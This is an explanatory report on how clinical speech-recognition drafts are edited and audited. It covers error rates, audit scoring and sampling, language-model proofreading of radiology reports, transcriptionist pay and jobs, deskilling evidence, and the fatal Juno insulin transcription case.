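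At an error rate of 4.6 percent, a 200-word radiology report still has about nine errors for the radiologist to find. That improves on the 7.4 errors per 100 words in the 2016 drafts, but in internal medicine MedASR's error rate was higher than that. Atiku and colleagues concluded from their review that speech recognition shifts effort from drafting to verifying, and that even the best systems need human correction. Wu and colleagues measured only the drafts, so their results can't show whether physicians now sign more accurate notes.

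Language models could take over part of the second reader's job. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, proofread 200 reports with planted errors. It caught 82.7 percent of the errors, while senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent and less senior ones 80.0 percent. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost three cents per report, compared with 25.1 seconds and 42 cents for the fastest human reader.

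Real reports are a harder test because errors are rarer. When Shen et al. (2026) ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on routine emergency radiology reports, it found 117 true errors, and 56.5 percent of its flags were correct. That implies about 90 false alarms, which a physician might well tolerate. But without the audio, such a program will still miss many wrong numbers that a transcriptionist would catch by listening.

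### Is a transcriptionist worth the money?

Susan Dooley, then president of AHDI, told Roop that a physician's time reviewing drafts costs $70 an hour and a documentation specialist's costs $16. This was an informal estimate from the head of the transcriptionists' trade body, and it doesn't account for how long each of them takes. At those rates, self-editing is cheaper if the physician needs less than about a quarter of the time the specialist would.

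In the Pittsburgh timings, self-editing took radiologists 16 extra seconds per report, which costs 31 cents at $70 an hour. A transcriptionist took 200 seconds, which costs 89 cents at $16 an hour. Dropping the transcriptionist therefore saves money, but only because the radiologist checks so quickly. If careful checking took 46 extra seconds or more, the transcriptionist would be cheaper. The threshold is lower still for radiologists who earn more than $70 an hour, as most American ones do.

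Pezzullo and colleagues found that speech recognition cost more overall. The radiologists they studied took 50 percent longer to dictate with it, even though the reports were 24 percent shorter. The extra time cost $6.10 per case.

These costs may not appear in a hospital's accounts. Mark Friedberg, who led a 2013 study of physicians' job satisfaction for the research organisation Rand, told AHDI members that costs may fall at first, because the hospital stops paying transcriptionists and doesn't pay physicians for the extra work. According to Roop, Friedberg expected dissatisfaction and burnout to cancel out the savings quickly. Maria French, who ran a company that sells clinical documentation services, told Roop that some hospitals later hired scribes to follow physicians and enter their notes. Avendano and colleagues put the cost of a scribe at about $50,000 a year, plus training.

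Many physicians would still rather keep the software. Weiner told Knudson that he couldn't imagine a shift without it, since a physician who sees 20 to 40 patients could hardly type all the notes. But he was comparing dictation with typing, and a physician can also dictate for a transcriptionist to correct.

Hospitals can vary the editing method by physician or by report. Robert Fleming of Nuance, which sold the leading radiology product, told AuntMinnie that the company recommended self-editing for users whose dictation the software recognised with at least 95 percent accuracy, and transcriptionists for the rest. MedASR would just meet that standard in radiology but not in family or internal medicine. A competitor, Agfa, let radiologists decide whether to send each draft to a human corrector, which works badly if radiologists underestimate how many errors they miss.

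## How the editors' work was audited

A second person rechecked a sample of the transcriptionists' finished work in a quality audit. Unlike physicians who correct their own dictation, transcriptionists were therefore supposed to find out what they had missed.

AHDI and the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA) published joint rules for these audits in 2010. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, relayed their advice in *Transcription translates to patient risk* (2015):

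- Auditors review every report by new staff, and by staff learning a new kind of work, before it reaches the record.
- They also review every report that an editor has flagged.
- For everyone else, including the physicians who dictate, they check a random 1 percent.
- Editors and physicians both get feedback on their errors.
- Quality assurance gets about 3 percent of the department's budget, as a starting point.

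All of this was voluntary. In the same notice, the Joint Commission complained of "almost no monitoring of documentation processes", so the rules describe what a conscientious department did, and it isn't clear how many departments followed them.

AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) drops both percentages and instead calls for auditing enough reports to reach 95 percent confidence, if the budget allows. Its sample worksheet still covers only 1,309 of the 105,531 lines an editor finished in a quarter, or 1.24 percent.

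A senior transcriptionist audits a report by comparing it with the recording. AHDI prefers to have this done before the physician signs, but deadlines often prevent it. Auditors then check signed reports, which they must do before the hospital deletes the audio. The editor receives the corrections with references and can contest them. Under a sample policy in AHDI's *Health Information Management* (2025), an editor who fails an audit may temporarily return to having every report reviewed, and repeated errors can lead to formal counselling. AHDI also suggests testing the auditors by having several of them score the same few documents separately.

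### Scoring a report

Each error costs points according to the harm it could do:

| Kind of error | Points lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: could affect care, billing or a legal case, or breaks privacy rules | 3 | "hyper" for "hypo", or a wrong dose |
| Noncritical: damages the document but not its meaning | 1 | A misspelled drug name |
| Minor | 0 to 0.5 | "there" for "their" |

Editors also lose three points if they fail to flag a critical contradiction in the dictation, so the audit tests whether they catch some of the doctor's own mistakes.

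The pass mark is 98, but AHDI allows two ways of calculating the score. Suppose an editor finishes a 200-line report but omits a "no" (3 points) and leaves "there" where it should say "their" (0.25 points).

- Subtracting from 100: 100 − 3.25 = 96.75, a fail
- Dividing by the number of lines: 100 − (3.25 / 200 × 100) = 98.4, a pass

A report of 150 lines or more can pass the second method with a critical error, a drawback AHDI acknowledges. The first method fails every report with a critical error, but AHDI recommends averaging the scores of several reports, so an editor who made one critical error in every other report, and no other errors, would average 98.5 and pass.

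The 2016 notes from Boston and Colorado show roughly how strict the pass mark is. After editing, the 217 notes had 41 clinically significant errors and 420 others. With three points deducted for each significant error and between zero and one for each of the others, the notes would have averaged between 97.5 and 99.4. The editing might well have passed, even though it left a significant error in 15 percent of notes. *Transcription's Holy Grail* (Roop, 2009) describes an earlier AHDI target that was harder to meet because it set a separate standard of 100 percent accuracy for critical errors.

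Companies could also raise their scores by choosing which errors to count. Dale Kivi, a business development executive who had helped write the 2010 rules, said in *Assessing Documentation Quality* (Chavis, 2018) that major speech recognition vendors ignored inserted and omitted text. Missing and added words made up 59 percent of the errors left in the edited 2016 notes, so a vendor who ignored them would have left more than half of the errors out of its score. Kivi also thought that reported scores such as 99.2 were impossible if auditors subtracted whole points from 100, but an average of several reports' scores can be fractional even when each score is a whole number.

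### What a 1 percent sample can detect

Kivi writes in *Transcription Quality Best Practices* that the 2010 rules called for random selection partly to stop anyone from submitting hand-picked reports. However, a randomly selected sample can still be too small.

An editor who finishes 40 reports a day has two audited in a five-day week, an average of 0.4 a day. In 2016, 14.7 percent of notes still had a clinically significant error after editing. If this editor's reports have the same error rate and the auditor misses nothing, the auditor finds a report with a significant error on average once every 1 / (0.4 × 0.147) = 17 working days. In that time the editor sends out 680 reports, about 100 of them with a significant error.

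The gaps grow as errors become rarer. The last column below assumes the auditor checks 24 of the editor's reports in a quarter of 60 working days.

| Reports with a significant error | Working days between finds | Chance that a quarter's audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 17 | 2% |
| 5% | 50 | 29% |
| 2% | 125 | 62% |
| 1% | 250 | 79% |

A clean quarter is therefore weak evidence that an editor is careful. The auditor would also be slow to notice an editor getting worse. If an editor's rate of bad reports doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the auditor would still have a 29 percent chance of finding at most one in the next quarter.

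The same sample is much more useful for judging a whole department. With 20 such editors, auditors would check 480 reports a quarter. If 14.7 percent had a significant error, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 11.5 to 18 percent. That is precise enough to spot a department doing much worse than last year, but not to identify the editors responsible.

AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2017) includes a formula for the number of audited reports needed to estimate an average score:

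reports needed = (1.96 × standard deviation of the scores / precision)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and AHDI sets the precision at 0.025 points. In its examples, a consistent editor needs 209 audited reports and an erratic one needs 1,985. At 0.4 reports a day, those audits would take about two years for the consistent editor and 20 for the erratic one.

Such precision is unnecessary when the pass mark is 98. Estimating the erratic editor's average to within a quarter of a point would take only 20 reports, or ten weeks. A more serious problem is that the formula relies on past scores. An editor whose recent audits happened to include no critical errors will have steady scores, so the formula will give a small sample size, and a small sample is likely to miss critical errors again.

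Random audits correct at most 1 percent of the reports. Any larger benefit has to come from editors learning from the feedback, and AHDI's 2025 guide cites no trial that tested whether they do. It cites only three articles from AHDI's own magazine and a talk by Zhou.

### Leaving a blank instead of guessing

Editors can direct a second reader to some of the likely errors by marking where they are unsure. AHDI tells them never to guess. An editor who can't make out a word should replay it at different speeds, look for the same information elsewhere in the report, consult reference works and the patient's chart, and then ask a senior colleague. If none of this works, the editor leaves a visible blank for the physician. *When Dictators Fail* (Schaeffer, 2014) quotes "if in doubt, leave it out" as the motto of Debra Randolph's department, according to Randolph, who managed documentation at a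 cancer centre in Florida.

Blanks and random audits reveal different errors. An editor leaves a blank only where they suspect a problem, so a confident mistake, such as hearing "15" for "50", goes unmarked. Only a random audit or an alert physician can catch it.

Editors can also misuse blanks. AHDI warns that an editor who leaves too many may be avoiding research or trying to work faster. But customers press transcription companies to return complete documents, even though outside editors often can't see the patient's chart or question the doctor.

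AHDI's own scoring could also discourage editors from leaving blanks. It lists blanks as an example of omitted text, which it counts as a critical error. An auditor who applied this literally would deduct three points for a blank, the same as for a wrong drug name. An editor would lose no points for a correct guess, so one worried about their score would have a reason to guess.

The practice also depends on physicians filling in the blanks, and some physicians in the 2016 sample signed notes without doing so. According to AHDI, some record systems can block signing until the physician has dealt with every blank, though a physician in a hurry might then guess as well.

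### Software that looks for errors

A program can read every report instead of 1 percent of them, but most of its alerts can be false when errors are rare.

Tests with planted errors don't show how many of a tool's alerts would be false on real reports. In *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, half of the 600 reports had planted errors. GPT-4 detected 89 percent of the factual errors, such as a wrong location, and 84 percent of the errors of interpretation. But on 10,000 real reports, only 6 percent of its alerts were correct, according to *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

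Kim's team tried to reduce false alarms by splitting the task into steps. A small language model first extracted the findings and conclusions from each report. A stronger model then listed possible errors, and a separate prompt re-examined each one. On 1,000 real reports, this method flagged 88, 14 of them correctly, while a single prompt flagged about 190, 12 of them correctly. Many of the single prompt's mistakes came from overly literal interpretation. For example, it flagged a contradiction between a pelvis without masses and cancer in the pelvic bones. Kim's team didn't have anyone search all 1,000 reports for errors, so the share of errors the software missed is unknown.

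Other programs have done much better. *RadCLARE* describes a program trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. In a test on 1,000 reports, it found 437 of 506 errors. The table compares four programs on reports without planted errors.

| Test | Faulty reports or errors found per 1,000 reports | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, three steps | 14 | 16% |
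| *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Qwen3 | 46 | 90% |
| Shen et al., DeepSeek-R1 | 146 | 57% |
| *RadCLARE* | 437 | 88% |

The tests counted different things as errors, and a program's alerts are more likely to be correct where errors are common. But that doesn't explain all of Qwen3's lead. It rarely flagged a correct report, and if it did equally well on reports with as few errors as Kim's, about 70 percent of its alerts would still be correct.

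Qwen3's result comes from 95,582 reports at a Chinese hospital, where senior radiologists had already reviewed their juniors' drafts. It detected 99 percent of the faulty reports, but the researchers counted only errors identifiable from the text alone. The average of its sensitivity (the share of faulty reports it flagged) and specificity (the share of correct reports it did not flag) fell from 99 percent at this hospital to 94 percent at a second one.

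The alerts are also less reliable for some of the most dangerous errors. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists checked 50 alerts of each type from a specially trained model. Both confirmed 84 percent of the alerts about transcription errors and 60 percent of those about left-right errors, but only 24 percent of those about a missing or added "no". At least one radiologist confirmed 62 percent of the alerts about "no", so the two disagreed on 38 percent. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a commercial program for finding left-right mix-ups had an accuracy of only 36 percent on 898 reports it had flagged, while a newer generative AI prototype reached 97.4 percent.

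False alarms matter less if an auditor handles them instead of a busy physician. An auditor who read the 88 reports flagged by Kim's software would find 14 with errors. In 88 reports chosen at random from the full set, the auditor would expect to find about one. The software could make an audit roughly ten times as productive, even though about five in six of its flags are false alarms. The department would still need a random sample, because it can't tell from the flagged reports how many errors the software misses.

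Reading the alerts costs more than generating them. Kim and colleagues estimated that the language models cost $5.57 per 1,000 reports and a radiologist's time costs $4.74 a minute. At a minute each, the 88 alerts would cost $417 to read, or about $30 for every faulty report found.

*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, published in 2025, says that tools that check for more than spelling and grammar errors were not routinely available in radiology departments.

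### Notes that escaped the audit

The Joint Commission's advice covered physicians as well as transcriptionists, but audits mostly covered only the transcriptionists' work. Judy Hinickle, who ran a transcription company, told Roop in 2009 that often no one reviewed what physicians entered directly into the record. Six years later David told Roop that record systems still had "no check on [dictation] quality". Dooley, then AHDI's president, added that accreditation inspectors hadn't looked at the quality of notes, which made that quality easier for administrators to ignore.

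There were exceptions, such as the Mayo Clinic's monthly proofreading of its radiologists' reports. Patt King, a transcription manager and AHDI official, told Chavis in 2018 that hospitals and vendors generally did audit front-end dictation, except perhaps in small practices. King's claim is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. AHDI began work on a separate guide, *Healthcare Documentation Integrity Auditing Best Practices*, only in June 2021, and described auditing clinicians' own notes as a "new approach". The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2022) quoted a judgement that systems for checking the accuracy of notes were "almost nonexistent".

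Auditors who did check physicians' notes usually had no recording, according to King, so they looked for contradictions. A sample review in AHDI's 2017 guide flags a note that recorded abdominal pain in one section and a painless abdomen in another. It also flags a note that said the patient was recovering from a hip replacement when the surgeon had replaced a knee. Auditors count a physician's errors on the review form, but the form has no pass mark, unlike the transcriptionists' score sheets.

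## What editing did to pay, skill and the workforce

Transcriptionists had to keep up both an audit score and a line count, and most were paid by the line. When back-end speech recognition came in, employers began to pay less per line. Complaints from people in the trade combine three claims that need separate evidence: that employers turned typing jobs into editing jobs and paid less for them, that the trained workforce shrank, and that people who rely on the software lose the ability to work without it. The evidence for lower line rates and a smaller workforce is fairly good, but the evidence for lost ability is thin and comes from another part of medicine.

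### What a line was worth

In the 2007 survey, David found that 53 percent of transcriptionists were paid by the unit of production, usually the line. Employers typically count 65 characters as a line, though no official standard requires this. In Schaeffer's *Life on the Low End of the Pay Scale* (2015), Susan Whatley, who taught transcription at a Florida college, put the usual rate at roughly eight cents a line.

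Edited lines paid less because employers expected editing to take less time. Cyndi Sandusky, a director of AHDI, told Chavis that an edited line typically paid 50 to 60 percent of the typing rate. Whatley put the figure at half. *MTs Seek a Fair Shake* (Eramo, 2012) quotes a transcriptionist whose rate was nine cents for typing and five for editing, and who spent 90 percent of her time editing. These are individual accounts in one trade magazine, not a survey, but they agree closely.

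Hourly earnings are the number of lines finished in an hour multiplied by the rate. To earn as much as before, an editor therefore needs this increase in output:

gain needed = (typing rate / editing rate) − 1

To earn as much as before, an editor has to produce 67 percent more lines if editing pays 60 percent of the typing rate, and 100 percent more if it pays half. The next table applies both rates to the gains that hospitals and clinics reported.

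| Reported gain in output | Hourly earnings at 60% of the typing rate | Hourly earnings at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% (fastest typists at Advanced Healthcare, Wisconsin) | 66–69% of before | 55–58% of before |
| 25% (a hospital system in Orlando) | 75% | 63% |
| 35–40% (all staff at Advanced Healthcare) | 81–84% | 68–70% |
| 80% (radiology at UPMC, Pittsburgh) | 108% | 90% |

Only the Pittsburgh gain would have kept earnings level, and only at the higher rate. The one randomised trial found that editing was slower than typing, which would have cut earnings by about half or more.

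Software vendors promised larger gains. In Hess's *Gauging Transcription's Temperature* (2007), Kulmeet Singh of Nuance claimed productivity gains of 50 to 150 percent. He also said that hospitals should get lower line rates in return, and that doubling productivity would halve the number of transcriptionists needed for the same work.

Paying less per line also shifts risk to the editor. The employer saves 40 to 50 percent on each line whether or not the editor works faster. If the draft is poor or the doctor mumbles, the editor spends more time for the same pay. Jill Devrick, a past president of AHDI who worked for 3M's health software business, wrote in 3M Health Information Systems' *Twenty Years of Transcription* that vendors had "touted (but not necessarily proven)" the productivity gains used to justify the lower rates.

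The fastest typists lost the most because they had the least room to speed up. Jay Vance told Eramo that experienced transcriptionists were "being penalized" by having to do twice as much for the same money. If the fastest typists were also the most knowledgeable, the best potential editors had the strongest reason to leave.

Whatley calculated that to earn $36,000 a year, a transcriptionist paid eight cents a line had to type 1,800 lines a day for 50 weeks, while an editor paid four cents had to finish 3,600. Sandusky believed the industry standard was 150 to 200 lines an hour. At that pace, an editor would need 18 to 24 hours to finish 3,600 lines and would earn $6 to $8 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25. Actual earnings were a little higher, at $8 to $10 an hour and $16 for the most productive editors, according to a 2018 analysis by Dale Kivi that Chavis cites.

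### The incentive to skim

Editors paid by the line earn more per hour when they finish sooner, whatever the reason. An editor who finishes 200 lines an hour at four cents a line earns $8. If they save a fifth of their time by replaying less of the audio, they finish 250 lines an hour and earn $10. If they instead spend ten minutes tracking down the name of a drug, they give up $1.33, the pay for about 33 lines. They lose no pay by leaving a blank or accepting the software's guess, unless an auditor happens to check that report.

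An audit of 1 percent of an editor's reports makes that unlikely on any given day. Some companies did more to punish carelessness. Sandusky's employer required a monthly average audit score of 99.65 percent. But more than 40 percent of the respondents to David's survey said that quality standards did not affect their pay or bonuses.

Editors could also lose pay for some of the text they were responsible for. Record systems began to fill in details such as the patient's name, birth date and record number automatically. Kivi told Eramo that some technology vendors advised hospitals not to pay transcriptionists for these characters, although transcriptionists still had to make sure they were correct. An error in these details can put a note in the wrong patient's record.

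It is much less clear how many editors gave in to the incentive. One transcriptionist who sometimes filled in as a team leader told Eramo that her company put production ahead of quality, and that some of the reports she saw "made my hair stand on end." David wrote that the effect of the pressure on accuracy was unknown. The accounts don't compare catch rates under hourly pay and line pay. The transcriptionists who edited the 2016 notes caught most of the errors. If they earned by the line, as many in the trade did, the incentive can't have stopped them from working carefully.

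Some employers avoided the problem. The Orlando hospital system paid an hourly rate plus a bonus that was the same for typed and edited lines. One proposal was to pay the full typing rate whenever the finished document differed from the draft by more than 60 percent. That would have helped with failed drafts that editors had to retype, but with few others. Most of the 2016 drafts were far too accurate to qualify, yet fixing their errors still took most of the skill.

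### Lawsuits over unpaid time

Line pay doesn't cover the time an editor spends on research, on emails, or waiting for work. In May 2012, 13 transcriptionists sued Transcend Services, a transcription company, in federal court in Illinois. They claimed that Transcend failed to pay overtime and paid only for "hands-on-keyboard time", which left them below the minimum wage once their other duties were counted. Vance told Eramo that everyone in the industry was waiting to see what would happen.

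Three former members of the Illinois case sued Transcend in Colorado in 2015. In *Morton et al v. Transcend Services, Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the District of Colorado approved their settlement, which was part of a global settlement, without deciding whether the practice was legal. Transcend maintained that it had paid for all the hours the three had reported and that its policies prohibited working off the clock. Both sides said that two of the women had overestimated their hours and that all three would receive more than their calculated losses. The settlement covered only their individual claims, so it did not change line pay.

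Other suits ended in much the same way. Two former employees of M\*Modal sued in May 2017, and *Medical Transcriptionists Seek Unpaid Wages in Suit Against MModal* (Shaak, 2018) describes the same complaint about pay for time at the keyboard. In August 2017, a federal court in Florida approved a settlement in *Seijas v. MMODAL Services, LTD., Inc* (2017). An earlier class action accused the transcription company MedQuist of underpaying its transcriptionists. *MedQuist class action suit is settled* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) reports that the company agreed to pay $1.1 million to AHDI for programmes to benefit transcriptionists and the industry, and $400,000 towards costs.

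### How far average pay fell

People in the trade thought pay had fallen steeply. Lee Tkachuk, who ran a transcription company, told Schaeffer in 2015 that salaries were often 30 to 50 percent lower than ten years earlier, and that the average had dropped from $55,000 to around $35,000. She added that benefits had improved.

Official figures show a smaller and later fall. The mean annual wage was $32,120 in 2007, far below the average that Tkachuk remembered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at $37,310 in May 2020. By May 2025 it was $41,710, according to *Medical Transcriptionist Salary* (2026) on Wagedex, a website that republishes the Bureau's data. After inflation, mean pay was about 6 percent below its 2007 level in 2020 and about 16 percent below it in 2025.

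Both accounts could be right, because the official average doesn't follow the same people over time. It leaves out the self-employed and anyone who has quit over low pay. It can also hide what happens to someone who moves from a hospital to a contractor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, last updated in October 2026, gives a median of $46,750 in hospitals. In administrative and support services, the category that includes transcription companies, the median is $33,280, or 29 percent less.

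Many transcriptionists moved from hourly pay to line pay when hospitals outsourced the work. UPMC, whose radiology transcriptionists had nearly doubled their output with speech recognition, outsourced its transcription to Nuance in 2013. Staff who had earned $12 to $22 an hour could move to Nuance for eight cents a line. Schaeffer relays a newspaper's account of Cindy Cromie, whose income for two weeks fell from $1,012 to $330. Nuance had to add $26.86 to bring her up to the minimum wage. Eight cents a line was about the normal rate for typing, so the drop seems to have come from the switch to line pay rather than from a lower rate for editing.

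Pay was also under pressure before editing became common. David found that incomes in 2007 were similar to those in a 1999 study by the consultancy Hay Group, although prices had risen by about a quarter. Cheaper transcription companies abroad were competing for the work, and electronic records let doctors pick items from menus instead of dictating them. The lower rate for edited lines is well documented, but nobody knows how much of the fall in annual pay it caused.

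### Half as many transcriptionists

The number of jobs fell by more than half in 18 years.

| Year | Jobs in the United States | Change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 86,990 | – |
| 2020 | 49,530 | −43% |
| 2022 | 48,680 | −2% |
| 2025 | 41,550 | −15% |

David reports the 2007 figure, the Bureau published the counts for 2020 and 2022, and Wagedex relays the 2025 count. The counts omit the self-employed and workers abroad. People in the industry thought the 2007 figure was too low, and the 2025 count may include people who sit with a doctor and take notes, because Wagedex lists "scribe" among the job titles for the occupation. The number of trained editors may therefore have fallen further than the table suggests.

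Singh predicted that the workforce would halve if productivity doubled, but the halving doesn't confirm his claim, because a job count can't separate productivity from other causes. Hospitals also needed fewer transcriptionists because physicians began to correct their own dictation, and because some of the work went abroad or was replaced by electronic forms.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline in transcriptionist jobs to almost stop, projecting a fall of 4 percent over a decade, from 42,000 in 2025 to 40,200 in 2035. Since 2007 the workforce has shrunk by an average of 4 percent every year. But the Bureau also notes that new software lets physicians document visits in real time and lets fewer transcriptionists handle more work. With ambient scribes now in most American hospitals, a faster decline than the Bureau projects seems more likely.

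The occupation still needs recruits. The Bureau projects 6,200 openings a year, or about one for every seven jobs, all of them to replace people who retire or move to other work.

### Where editors learned the work

Many editors learned by typing from recordings. In the 2007 survey, 47 percent of respondents hadn't graduated from any transcription training programme, and many of the older ones had started before such programmes existed. Someone who types from a recording has to work out every word, but a beginner who starts with a draft can accept a wrong word without ever learning the right one.

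Beginners were also expensive, because someone had to check all their reports. Employers often avoided that cost by requiring at least two years of experience, according to David. New graduates could get that experience only from an employer willing to train them, and companies cutting prices to keep customers had little money for training.

However, David's survey suggests at most a modest slowdown in recruitment by 2007. Of his respondents, 36.2 percent had worked in the field for one to nine years, and another 6 percent for less than a year. About 10 percent had less than three years' experience, compared with the 13 percent or so that would be expected if equal numbers had joined each year and nobody had left. But the survey came before most of the fall in jobs, and nearly a third of respondents already had 20 years or more in the field. By 2025, anyone in that group who was still working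 would have had at least 38 years' experience.

For a while, employers in the shrinking trade could hire experienced people instead of training beginners. In 2012 Kivi described a "flood" of transcriptionists looking for work, many of whom hadn't moved to editing. A shortage of editors may therefore not become visible until these veterans retire. The Bureau now describes the usual entry route as a certificate that typically takes less than a year, with no on-the-job training. If that is accurate, new editors have to learn in a course much of what their predecessors learned over years of typing. There seem to be no figures on whether the new editors catch fewer errors.

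### The case for editing

Some transcriptionists thought editing was a better job. Kathryn Hill, who had 27 years' experience and worked in quality assurance, told Hess that editing raised transcriptionists to a higher level and that "it's the brain that matters now, not the fingers". David told Schaeffer in 2008 that he had met people who loved editing and others who didn't.

Editing may also have been easier on the body than typing. Typing all day exposed transcriptionists to repetitive strain injuries, and those paid by the line lost income when they had to slow down. Editing generally takes fewer keystrokes per line, which let some of them stay in the trade. It didn't help people with failing eyesight, as David points out, and an editor who has to finish twice as many lines loses part of the benefit. Hill also hoped to relieve wrists and backs, but through templates and standard wording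 rather than editing.

If editing is a separate skill, and good typists can be poor editors, the loss of typing jobs may matter less than it appears, because trainers could teach people to find errors from the start instead of hoping that typists will learn to do it. But David also found that the two jobs draw on the same knowledge of medicine and language. An editor who has never had to make sense of a difficult recording unaided may know how to check a draft but lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong.

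If editing takes more skill, the lower rate is also hard to defend. Debbie Hahn, a transcriptionist who considered editing the more complex job, told Eramo it should pay more. Hill, who welcomed the change, said lower rates for edited lines worked against it.

Part of the job became less skilled. Sandusky told Chavis that editors leave run-on sentences, abbreviations and slang as the doctor dictated them. Hill called such verbatim work "an insult" and refused to do it. The remaining work focused more on medical accuracy, the part of the job that matters most to patients.

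### Do people lose the ability?

Pay and job counts can't show whether editors lost skills. That would require testing the same transcriptionists before and after several years of editing, which none of the transcription research described so far did. Editors still listen to recordings all day, so they presumably keep their ability to understand dictation. Their typing speed and their habit of asking whether the doctor's words make sense are more likely to fade.

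The best-known evidence of lost ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

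The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures for examinations done without AI:

| | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

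Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes are possible. The researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the patients may have differed between the periods, detection may vary with the season, or it may already have been falling.

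Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have come to expect a marker on the screen and searched less carefully when there was none. A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but the harm to patients with missed adenomas would be the same.

Learners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of doctors trained with AI detection and doctors trained without it. Those trained with AI scored better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result. The software also marks something the trainee can then inspect, and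 trainees may learn more from that than from a finished draft.

Neither study involved writing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in 2026, looked for direct evidence of deskilling across clinical reasoning and found it only in the Polish colonoscopy study. No one has tested whether clinicians who let software write their notes become worse at writing them, or at noticing what is missing from a note.

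## Who is liable for an uncorrected error

If an error gets past everyone who checked a note and harms a patient, a court may have to decide who should have caught it. A well-known American case involved a single wrong number.

### The insulin case

In March 2008, Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, treated Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, for a clogged dialysis port. She then went to a rehabilitation facility. Her doctor had prescribed 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin, but the typed discharge summary listed 80. Staff there gave her 80 units. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she died on 27 March without regaining consciousness.

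Rubin, Russell and Cohn (2013), in *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, trace how the wrong dose reached Juno. The doctor dictated the summary, and the hospital's American transcription company passed the work to two subcontractors in India. A hospital nurse then needed her medication list for the transfer. The records department was scanning the forms with the correct doses, so the nurse took the doses from the typed summary, which the doctor had not reviewed or signed. The nurse copied them onto an admission order that already had the doctor's signature. The order looked valid to the rehabilitation facility.

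The Joint Commission describes this case as "related to" speech recognition, but also says that the hospital's summary went abroad for transcription. Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards* refers to a transcriptionist who misheard the doctor, and none of the accounts mentions recognition software. The case therefore seems to have involved ordinary typed transcription and isn't evidence about the accuracy of speech recognition.

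Juno's estate sued the hospital and the transcription companies. The doctor may also have been a defendant at first. ProAssurance's *When the Stakes Are High* (2023), a malpractice insurer's course for physicians, cites the verdict report as *Juno v. Amare*, and Great Trials Podcast's *Episode 041* says Dr Amare dictated the orders. But Rubin and colleagues don't list the doctor among the defendants, and no account explains when or why any claim against the doctor ended.

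| Party | Part in the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating doctor | Dictated eight units and never saw the summary | Not among the defendants listed at trial |
| Thomas Hospital | Its nurse copied the dose from an unsigned summary | Found negligent, later settled |
| Precyse, the American transcription company | Passed the work to subcontractors | Found negligent, later settled |
| Medusind and Sam Tech, the Indian subcontractors | Typed the summary with 80 units | Medusind settled; Sam Tech did not contest the verdict |
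| Rehabilitation facility | Gave 80 units without questioning the dose | Not among the defendants listed at trial |

In December 2012, the jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded the family $140 million. None of the accounts gives a percentage split of fault. The Joint Commission describes the award as punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendants rather than compensate the family.

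The jury had heard that the hospital saved two cents a line by outsourcing. If Juno's summary was as long as the average dictation in the 2016 study of notes from Boston and Colorado, the hospital saved about a dollar on it. According to Rubin and colleagues, officials from the American company testified that the subcontractors worked to American quality standards, but the subcontractors' own officials testified that they did not.

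The family's lawyer, George Finkbohner, told Business Alabama that reviewers in Mumbai were supposed to check the text before it went back to the hospital, but no one followed the procedure. American transcriptionists whose job was now to train the Indian staff and review their work had complained about its quality, and one with more than 25 years' experience lost her job after complaining. This is the winning side's account, although six former Precyse employees testified that the transcripts were poor. Finkbohner had suggested $70 million to the jury, which awarded $140 million.

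AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reports that the hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. The hospital, Precyse and Medusind eventually settled confidentially, so the amount the family received is not public. The accounts disagree about the timing. Rubin and colleagues say one of the Indian companies reportedly settled just before the verdict, while Business Alabama says Medusind settled afterwards.

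### Why so few cases mention transcription

When Finkbohner took over the Juno case, it was a claim about a mistake in giving medication. "It looked like a fumble," he told Business Alabama. He thought 80 units was far too much, asked where the number had come from, and found the transcription error. Preparing the case then took him four years and 47 depositions (sworn interviews with witnesses).

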